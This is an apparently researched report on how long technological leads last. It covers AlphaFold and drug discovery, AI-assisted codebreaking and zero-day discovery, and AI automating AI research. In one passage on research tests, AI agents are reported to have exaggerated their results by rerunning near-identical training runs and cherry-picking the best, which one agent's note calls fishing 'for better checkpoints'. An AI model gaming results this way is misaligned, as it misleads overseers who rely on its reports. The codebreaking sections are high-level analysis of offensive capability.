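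The exclusivity period therefore fell from about seven months for AlphaFold 2 to about four for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind's published description made AlphaFold 3 easier to copy, so these figures don't show how long a fully secret system would have stayed ahead.

### What Isomorphic Labs keeps private

In February 2026 Isomorphic described a new set of models for designing drugs and reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules fit proteins. It published results, but not the code or a full account of the method. AlQuraishi considered the work a major advance but pointed out that outsiders knew none of the details. The lead is also harder to check than AlphaFold's in 2020, which was measured in a blind contest, because Isomorphic chose and ran the comparisons itself.

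AlQuraishi foresaw this secrecy in 2020. He expected DeepMind to make a serious attempt at predicting how drugs bind to proteins, and thought much of the work might never become public because of its commercial value. He also thought data would be a greater obstacle than before. AlphaFold 2 learned from a public archive, but drug companies own many of the measurements of drugs bound to proteins.

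Private data could make a lead last longer, since a rival that worked out the method would still lack the data to train on. But drug companies hold much of that data, and they are potential competitors as well as customers. In 2025 a group that included AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began preparing to train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on their private structures. The Boltz team had meanwhile released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Isomorphic may well be ahead of both, but outsiders can't tell by how many months.

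### From a predicted structure to a drug

AlphaFold's clearest reward was scientific recognition. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The work brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, and Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside the company. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the team, and Jumper had announced that he was moving to Anthropic.

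Other scientists got much of the benefit. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared about 530,000 proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 had predicted with differing quality. For proteins with usable predictions along their whole length, laboratories submitted 41% more measured structures after the release. Follow-up work on proteins that researchers had already studied rose by 64%. The predictions led to more experiments, but shifted them towards familiar proteins.

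Isomorphic has the best chance of profiting from the lead. In January 2024 it agreed partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. They paid $82.5 million upfront and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects reach a series of goals, so most of the deals' value depends on drugs that don't exist yet.

A predicted structure helps with only part of the work of making a drug:

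1. Researchers choose a protein that seems to cause or sustain a disease.
2. They use its structure to look for a pocket where a molecule could attach and change how the protein behaves.
3. Chemists find a molecule that fits and alter it until it binds strongly, reaches the right part of the body and leaves other proteins alone.
4. They test it in cells and animals for signs of harm.
5. Doctors test it on people, usually in three phases, to check its safety, find the right dose and see whether it works.
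6. A regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve it.

AlphaFold 2 helped mainly with the second step, and only partly. It predicted protein structures without a drug attached, but chemists often need to know the pocket's shape to within about one angstrom after the drug has bound. Proteins also move and switch between shapes. Anton can simulate this motion, but AlphaFold 2 normally gives a single structure. AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic's newer models are more useful for the third step because they include the drug.

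Even perfect structure predictions would not speed up the slowest steps of drug development. If finding a structure took one year of a 12-year project, getting it instantly would shorten the project by only a twelfth. AlQuraishi made a similar argument in 2020, noting that most of the cost comes in the later stages. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they are unsafe or because acting on the target protein doesn't help the patient. A better model could still raise the success rate by providing better molecules to test, but showing that would take years of trial results.

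Isomorphic had no drug in human trials at the start of 2026. Hassabis, who also runs the company, had hoped to start trials in 2025 but now expected the first by the end of 2026. If a drug entered trials then and took a typical six to eight years to reach approval, it would go on sale in the early 2030s, more than a decade after AlphaFold 2's victory.

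## AI that breaks codes and finds software flaws

A lead in codebreaking or finding software flaws depends on secrecy far more than a lead in chips does. A way to read someone else's encrypted messages is valuable as soon as it works, and most valuable while nobody else knows about it. It can suddenly become worthless if the people sending the messages switch to a different code. Similarly, a program's maker can end an attacker's advantage by patching the flaw. A predicted protein structure, by contrast, stays useful when other laboratories have it too, but turning it into a drug takes years of further work.

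Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. RSA, one of the oldest encryption systems still in wide use, depends on this difficulty. Similar systems produce digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software. Anyone who could do the reverse calculation could read encrypted messages or forge signatures.

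### Why the size of an improvement can mislead

An attack that is a million times faster than the previous one may break a system or make no practical difference, depending on how much work breaking the system took before. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. The model did most of the work, alongside one researcher, over about a week. The Hacker News (2026) reported how much the attack reduced the estimated work of breaking each version of HAWK.

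| Version | Steps before | Steps after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

At a billion steps a second, 2⁶⁴ steps take 585 years and 2³⁸ take less than five minutes, so HAWK-256 went from fairly safe to useless. HAWK-512 lost far more of its strength in proportion, but 2¹⁰⁸ steps would still take the same machine about ten million billion years. Yudkowsky described this kind of threshold, where a technique is nearly worthless until it is good enough. The performance ratio alone doesn't show which side of the threshold an attack is on.

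The HAWK attack gave Anthropic no practical power over anyone because nobody was using HAWK yet. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards process within a week. If they had learned of the weakness ten years later, after governments and companies had adopted HAWK, replacing it would have taken much longer.

### The RSA factoring record

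Progress in breaking RSA is public because researchers compete to factor a published list of challenge numbers, each the product of two primes. Longer numbers, measured in binary digits (bits), are generally harder to factor. Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues factored a 768-bit number in 2009, as Scientific American reported at the time. The record reached 829 bits in February 2020 and stood for six and a half years.

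The factoring record was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition used its coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, a date recorded in Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the two men ran it on idle machines.

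Between 2009 and 2020 the record rose by 61 bits, or about 6 bits a year. The last column of the table uses a standard formula for the work needed to factor a number N with the best published method:

work ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

| Size of number | Factored | Position against 6 bits a year | Work, with 829 bits as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | 2009 | start of trend | 0.16 |
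| 829 bits | February 2020 | on trend | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 1 year behind | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 4.6 years ahead | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | not publicly | | 200 |

Lu's result was behind the trend, even though it was the first record in years. Weis's was between four and five years ahead of it, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The trend is weak evidence, since its rate comes from only two records.

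The jump probably happened because people had put little effort into the problem. The 896-bit number took about 6.7 times as much work as the 829-bit one. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, computing per dollar improves that much in less than five years, and more than six years had passed between the two records. Someone could have set a similar record earlier by spending months rewriting the software for GPUs. AI agents reduced that work enough for it to be a side project, and two people did it almost at once.

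Lu therefore held the record for just over two weeks. Weis may have started before Lu's announcement, so copying such a result could take longer than that. Still, the short gap suggests that a company can't expect to stay ahead for long when it uses widely available agents to improve public software.

Neither record threatens ordinary users. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in a conventional cipher. Most websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits, and by the formula, factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring Weis's number. Some old equipment still has 1,024-bit keys, which would take only about 30 times as much. Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations that own data centres full of GPUs. No public record shows that any of them has broken a 1,024-bit key, but an organisation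 that had done so would have good reason not to announce it.

### Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography

A large quantum computer could break RSA and the other common public-key systems, so governments have been preparing replacements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved two called ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker would have to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which seem to be hard even for quantum computers.

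On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found on these problems. The most important paper describes an attack on lattices with the extra mathematical structure that makes the two standards efficient. The attack works only on quantum computers. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattices without that structure, which are slower to use. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks before publication.

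The attack is quasi-polynomial, so the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets bigger, but it can still be slow on problems of ordinary size. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)². For n = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰, so the new one is useless. For n = 8,192, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2³³⁸⁰, which is far fewer, although both are too slow to run in practice.

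The real standards are in a similar position. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of 21 academic and industry cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Attacks that cryptographers already knew need far fewer operations but are still highly impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more components of that size, which limits how much the slower growth in n helps an attacker.

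The panel expects other researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether this will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards, choosing their strongest settings, combining them with systems based on different mathematics, and designing software so that engineers can quickly replace a method. NIST (2026) also said it remains confident in its standards. It has already chosen a backup, HQC, that doesn't use lattices.

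The lattice results were a large theoretical advance in codebreaking, but they gave Anthropic no usable lead. Publishing them also let every competitor build on them. Researchers had recently built on a mathematical result from OpenAI in the same way, using it to find slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices.

### The discoveries that nobody has published

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other US government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant systems at once. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call.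 An academic cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He told journalists that his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to use it, and said it would remain a matter for national security agencies.

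Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current systems while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish their methods.

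The official statements don't name the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that researchers had broken a widely used system based on elliptic curves, though cryptographers call a system "broken" long before anyone can read its messages. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, reached a similar conclusion by studying which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the announcements. Outsiders don't know how much computation the attack requires, so they can't tell whether it is closer to the case of HAWK-256 or HAWK-512.

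The most useful fact for judging leads is that two companies found the weaknesses independently within months of each other. One reason this could happen is the cost of searching. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory describe in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* how AI changes problems whose answers are cheap to check. They estimate that a small team of experts might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

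1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 10,000 attempts and more than 99% with 50,000. At the Los Alamos estimate, 50,000 attempts would cost perhaps $15,000. These probabilities are optimistic because one model's attempts resemble each other and tend to fail together. Still, a search this cheap can suddenly give one developer a result that years of expert work hadn't produced, but any rival with a similar model can run the same search.

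### What a secret codebreaker could have gained

The most famous case of secret codebreaking is Britain's success against Enigma, the machine that enciphered much of Germany's military radio traffic in the Second World War. From mid-1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages to German submarines in the Atlantic quickly enough for the navy to steer convoys around them. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked there, later estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. His estimate is hard to test because, without codebreaking, other parts of the war effort might have made up some of the difference.

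The British had to limit how they used the information, because unexplained successes would have made the Germans suspicious. Before attacking supply ships they had located by reading Enigma messages, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. Germany never discovered the codebreaking, but on 1 February 1942 its navy gave the Atlantic submarines a machine with a fourth rotor as a precaution, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages again until December. Britain kept the story from the public until 1974.

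A government that secretly broke one of today's common systems would have a similar problem. It could read messages without leaving a trace, but forging a signature to install spyware would risk revealing the break. It would also have a huge archive of messages, which Bletchley Park mostly lacked. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). An agency with such an archive could start reading years of old messages on the first day, and switching to a new system later would not protect those messages.

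A private company would gain much less. It has no archive of intercepted messages, and using the attack would be a crime in most countries. It could sell the attack to a government, but then the government would hold the lead. If breaking each key took a lot of computing, even an intelligence agency would have to save the attack for its most important targets, which would fit Whitehouse's remark about national security.

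The secret would keep its full value only until a rival found the same weakness or the targets changed systems. Changing systems is slow, and Britain wants its highest-priority ones to move to quantum-resistant methods by the end of 2030. The American deadlines for the most important government systems are 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures, with everything else to follow by 2035. But the switch was well under way before the discoveries, so a secret attack would have exposed less traffic each year. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has quantum-resistant protection.

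Rediscovery looks like the tighter limit on a lead. If either OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, the other would still have found the weaknesses. Google was also working on AI codebreaking until November. Chinese models have usually been about half a year behind American ones, so a Chinese developer might make the same discovery around the spring or summer of 2027. That would be about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems, but years before the government deadlines. A Chinese developer could take longer, since the American companies used models more advanced than any they had released.

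It could also happen sooner, because rivals now know there is something to find. The Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, and then learned from the Smyth Report which methods had worked. AI companies and governments have so far withheld the equivalent details, but they couldn't keep the existence of the discoveries secret for long. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography work has been on hold since October. By 28 November, the Guardian was reporting on significant unpublished findings.

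All this assumes that the companies were first. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information know whether it had already found the weaknesses. If it had, the US government may have had a lead of years that ended when two companies reported the same weaknesses. Los Alamos's Generous and colleagues likewise warn that other countries would hide any such breakthrough, so the lack of announcements from China or Russia is weak evidence that they haven't made one.

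The NSA may now get a more regular advantage. Faisal reports that it has proposed rules giving it a first look at important codebreaking results from AI companies and requiring security clearances for the researchers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such work. Faisal says the agency requested the pause, while Soghoian describes it as a shutdown that the NSA imposed. The proposed rules would also limit how ordinary customers could use AI for codebreaking, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The rules would give the US government a head start on American discoveries but wouldn't slow developers in other countries.

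### Models that find software flaws

Software flaws are far more common than weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, and usually much easier to fix. Zero-days, which are flaws that the program's maker doesn't yet know about, are the most valuable to an attacker. In the past, an expert could take weeks or months to find a serious one in well-tested software.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost four months before the HAWK result. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-days without human help, on a larger scale than human researchers or any automated tool, according to Brave New Coin's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Is a Bigger Threat to DeFi Than Quantum Computing*. It limited access to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted the makers of widely used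 software to be able to fix their flaws before attackers had anything as good.

A company that kept such a model for attacks would have an advantage of a different kind from a secret codebreaker's, because it could lose any one flaw and find another. The number of secret flaws it held at any time would be roughly

stock of secret flaws = flaws found per month × average months before someone else finds or fixes one

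Suppose an attacker used a model to find 200 serious flaws a month, and each stayed secret for six months on average. The attacker would have about 1,200 secret flaws at any time. If software makers then got an equally good model and cut the average time to one month, that stock would fall to 200, even though the attacker's model was no worse. The attacker would probably also find fewer flaws each month, as the makers removed the easier ones. Giving defenders early access to such a model therefore reduces the value of every similar model built later.

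Outsiders also get most of the benefit. Competitors of Apple or Microsoft that use their products get the same patches as everyone else, as do households whose phones update automatically. Organisations that install updates slowly gain less. They may even be worse off for a while, because a published patch can help attackers identify the flaw.

The time that the restricted release gave defenders depends on when others built comparable models. The blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) confirms that Mythos Preview was still unreleased on 29 July, just over 16 weeks after its announcement. By the autumn OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had an unreleased model that could find cryptographic weaknesses on its own. Codebreaking and finding software flaws are different skills, but OpenAI's model makes it unlikely that Anthropic was still far ahead.

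Open-weight models are a greater worry, because no company can withdraw access to them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had been relatively weak at hacking, but on 23 October the company released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports these scores on one hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor | 33% |
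| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. That raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but its predecessor had failed two-thirds of the time. Most hacking ability seems to come with strong general programming ability, so leaving out the dangerous examples removes only part of the skill. Moonshot made the model's weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Someone with the weights could train some of the missing skill back in.

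That was just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The scores don't include Mythos Preview, so they can't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with it. A model's high score on a fixed set of tasks may also be weak evidence that it can find new flaws in heavily tested software. The seven months are better seen as the time defenders had before a strong hacking model became freely available. That is close to the usual gap between American and Chinese models, which suggests that Anthropic's lead in this application came mostly from its general lead in AI.

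Seven months is long enough to repair many flaws in a browser or operating system that updates automatically, but much too short to change an encryption standard or fix equipment that nobody updates. By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned all organisations, not just software makers, that progress in leading AI models had changed the risks they face. Its companion article, *Cryptographic agility*, advises them to prepare to replace encryption methods faster than they have before. If an organisation can do this in weeks, an attacker who secretly knows how to break its old encryption can read its new messages only for those weeks.

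## AI used to do AI research

A company with an early lead in AI research might be able to extend it, because the research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. By contrast, a software flaw loses its value to an attacker once someone fixes it, and most leads in chips have shrunk as rivals bought or built something similar.

### How much a faster laboratory gains

If a laboratory does research at s times its rivals' speed for t years, it gains a lead of

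lead gained = (s − 1) × t

measured in years of progress at the rivals' speed. A laboratory that works twice as fast for six months does a year's research while its rivals do half a year's, so it gains half a year. At ten times the speed, it does five years' research and gains four and a half.

Leaks and imitation reduce this lead. The table shows how much of it remains if rivals copy part of the leader's extra progress by the end of the six months.

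| Share that rivals copy | Lead at twice the speed | Lead at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| Half | 3 months | 2.3 years |
| 80% | 5 weeks | 11 months |

Rivals would probably speed up too. Suppose the nearest one is four months behind, and any laboratory that reaches a certain level of AI becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader has done research that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. The rival then needs only four months to do the same research. In Kokotajlo's terms, the leader's hoard of secret ideas has grown by the same factor as the pace of general progress. Its clock-time lead is still four months, but it can do far more in that time than before.

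### Forethought's model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, models what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, model designs and data. The paper holds the number of chips fixed to test whether software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating.

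Full automation would first bring a huge increase in research labour. In early 2025, the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach millions within a few years. But the first copies might be very inefficient. If each took thousands of times as long as an expert to do the same work, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

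After that, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AIs that each write one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs instead of one.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
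| Papers needed, if the number triples each time | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number grows by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows if the number of papers triples, and speeds up if that number grows by half. If progress kept speeding up that way, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

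The general model replaces papers with a single number, r, which measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

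Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Second doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 10 months |
| 1 | 30 days | 5 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 2.4 months |

Software would improve 32-fold within a year even at an r of 0.7. Eth and Davidson think AI already improves at roughly this rate from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

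Past research gives a rough idea of r. For image recognition, Epoch AI's middle estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson put r for current AI software between 1 and 4, because the historical measures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a system's main training. The evidence for these estimates is weak. The image recognition study uses the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort, and it measures the cost of training a system, whereas the model depends on the cost of running one.

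Whether a lead grows depends largely on the same number. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, always two months behind. In the slowing version of the example, the two-month lead is worth a whole doubling at first. By the fifth doubling, which takes ten months, it is worth only a fifth of one. In the accelerating version, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's after two months and about 16 times as efficient after seven.

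### Why outsiders might see a jump

This model doesn't require a jump in capability. Each improvement is ordinary and builds on the last, and only the time between them changes. How sudden the acceleration would be depends partly on how long improvements take to put into use. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, while improvements made after training take much less. Getting better chip technology into factories and building up a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years, so software progress would speed up first.

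Automation will also arrive piece by piece. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Steady progress through such a list could still speed up research suddenly, because under Amdahl's law most of the speed-up comes with the last few tasks. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. Forethought cites estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 20 times faster, but calls them very speculative.

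How sudden progress looks to outsiders also depends on when companies release their models. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its software normally doubles in efficiency over that time. If the doubling time falls to one month, the next release will be 64 times as efficient as the last. Customers would see a single sudden jump, even though the company's staff had watched the software double each month.

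### Whether computing power is the real limit

Automating AI research would add researchers but not chips, and the research depends on experiments that can occupy thousands of chips. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing fast, so that growth may have caused some of the progress.

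Eth and Davidson have several replies:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can often predict a large model's results from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- AI researchers could check experiments for errors beforehand and stop them as soon as the answer was clear.
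- Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need few large experiments.

Eth and Davidson accept that these methods might only partly make up for the shortage. Researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. They therefore lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both accelerating and slowing progress, so we can't tell from the model which to expect.

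Training time is a separate obstacle, because progress can't double every few days if every new generation needs months of training. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could let them train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips, while if it is above one, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. The table uses a standard formula to show how much faster research would go with more researchers and the same chips, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

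| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | no faster |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the real figure in 2025, using data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got about 2.6 when they counted all computing used for research, but close to zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run. The argument depends almost entirely on which measure is used, and four companies provide too little data to settle it.

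OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits ease. It reports that in August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one type of training on such models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers almost immediately filled about 85% of the freed capacity with work on other models. This one episode suggests that they had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

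If computing power is the main limit, a lead in automated research will mostly go to companies that already have the most chips, and rivals could anticipate much of it.

### Tests of AI on whole research projects

Two studies in 2026 gave AI agents complete research projects, and the agents did badly in both. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method that matched the results of a recent human-designed technique, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

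Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and the gain seems to have come from methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best, which makes a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

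The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of the human technique. Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the technique, but neither model fully matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the full paper. The agents therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original papers' authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

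The agents' judgement was the main problem. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and made no major changes of direction after that. When AI reviewers pointed out faults, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

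Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the agents' versions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known sceptics of explosive AI progress. Epoch AI's test covered only one technique. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure, so both results will probably soon be out of date.

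These tests are more relevant to full automation than to smaller speed-ups, because an agent that can't run a project can still save a researcher a lot of time.

### Measured speed-ups inside the laboratories

Companies can easily count the code their staff produce. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

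An eightfold increase in code can come with a smaller increase in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the size of that increase. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and the other half could not speed up at all, even instant coding would only double the output of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the rest of the work has adapted too. Under several standard economic models, Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful when code takes so little effort to write. One reader objected that people may now test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often, and some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with the conclusion.

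OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one day before June. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that it had more computing power too. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

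Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents could complete 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Because their skills are so uneven, the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time.

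Asking researchers how much faster they work is less reliable. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, partly because people are bad at estimating such effects.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings:

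| Measure | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall rate of progress, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth in Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same calculation with models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | about 80% | substantially uncertain |

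METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

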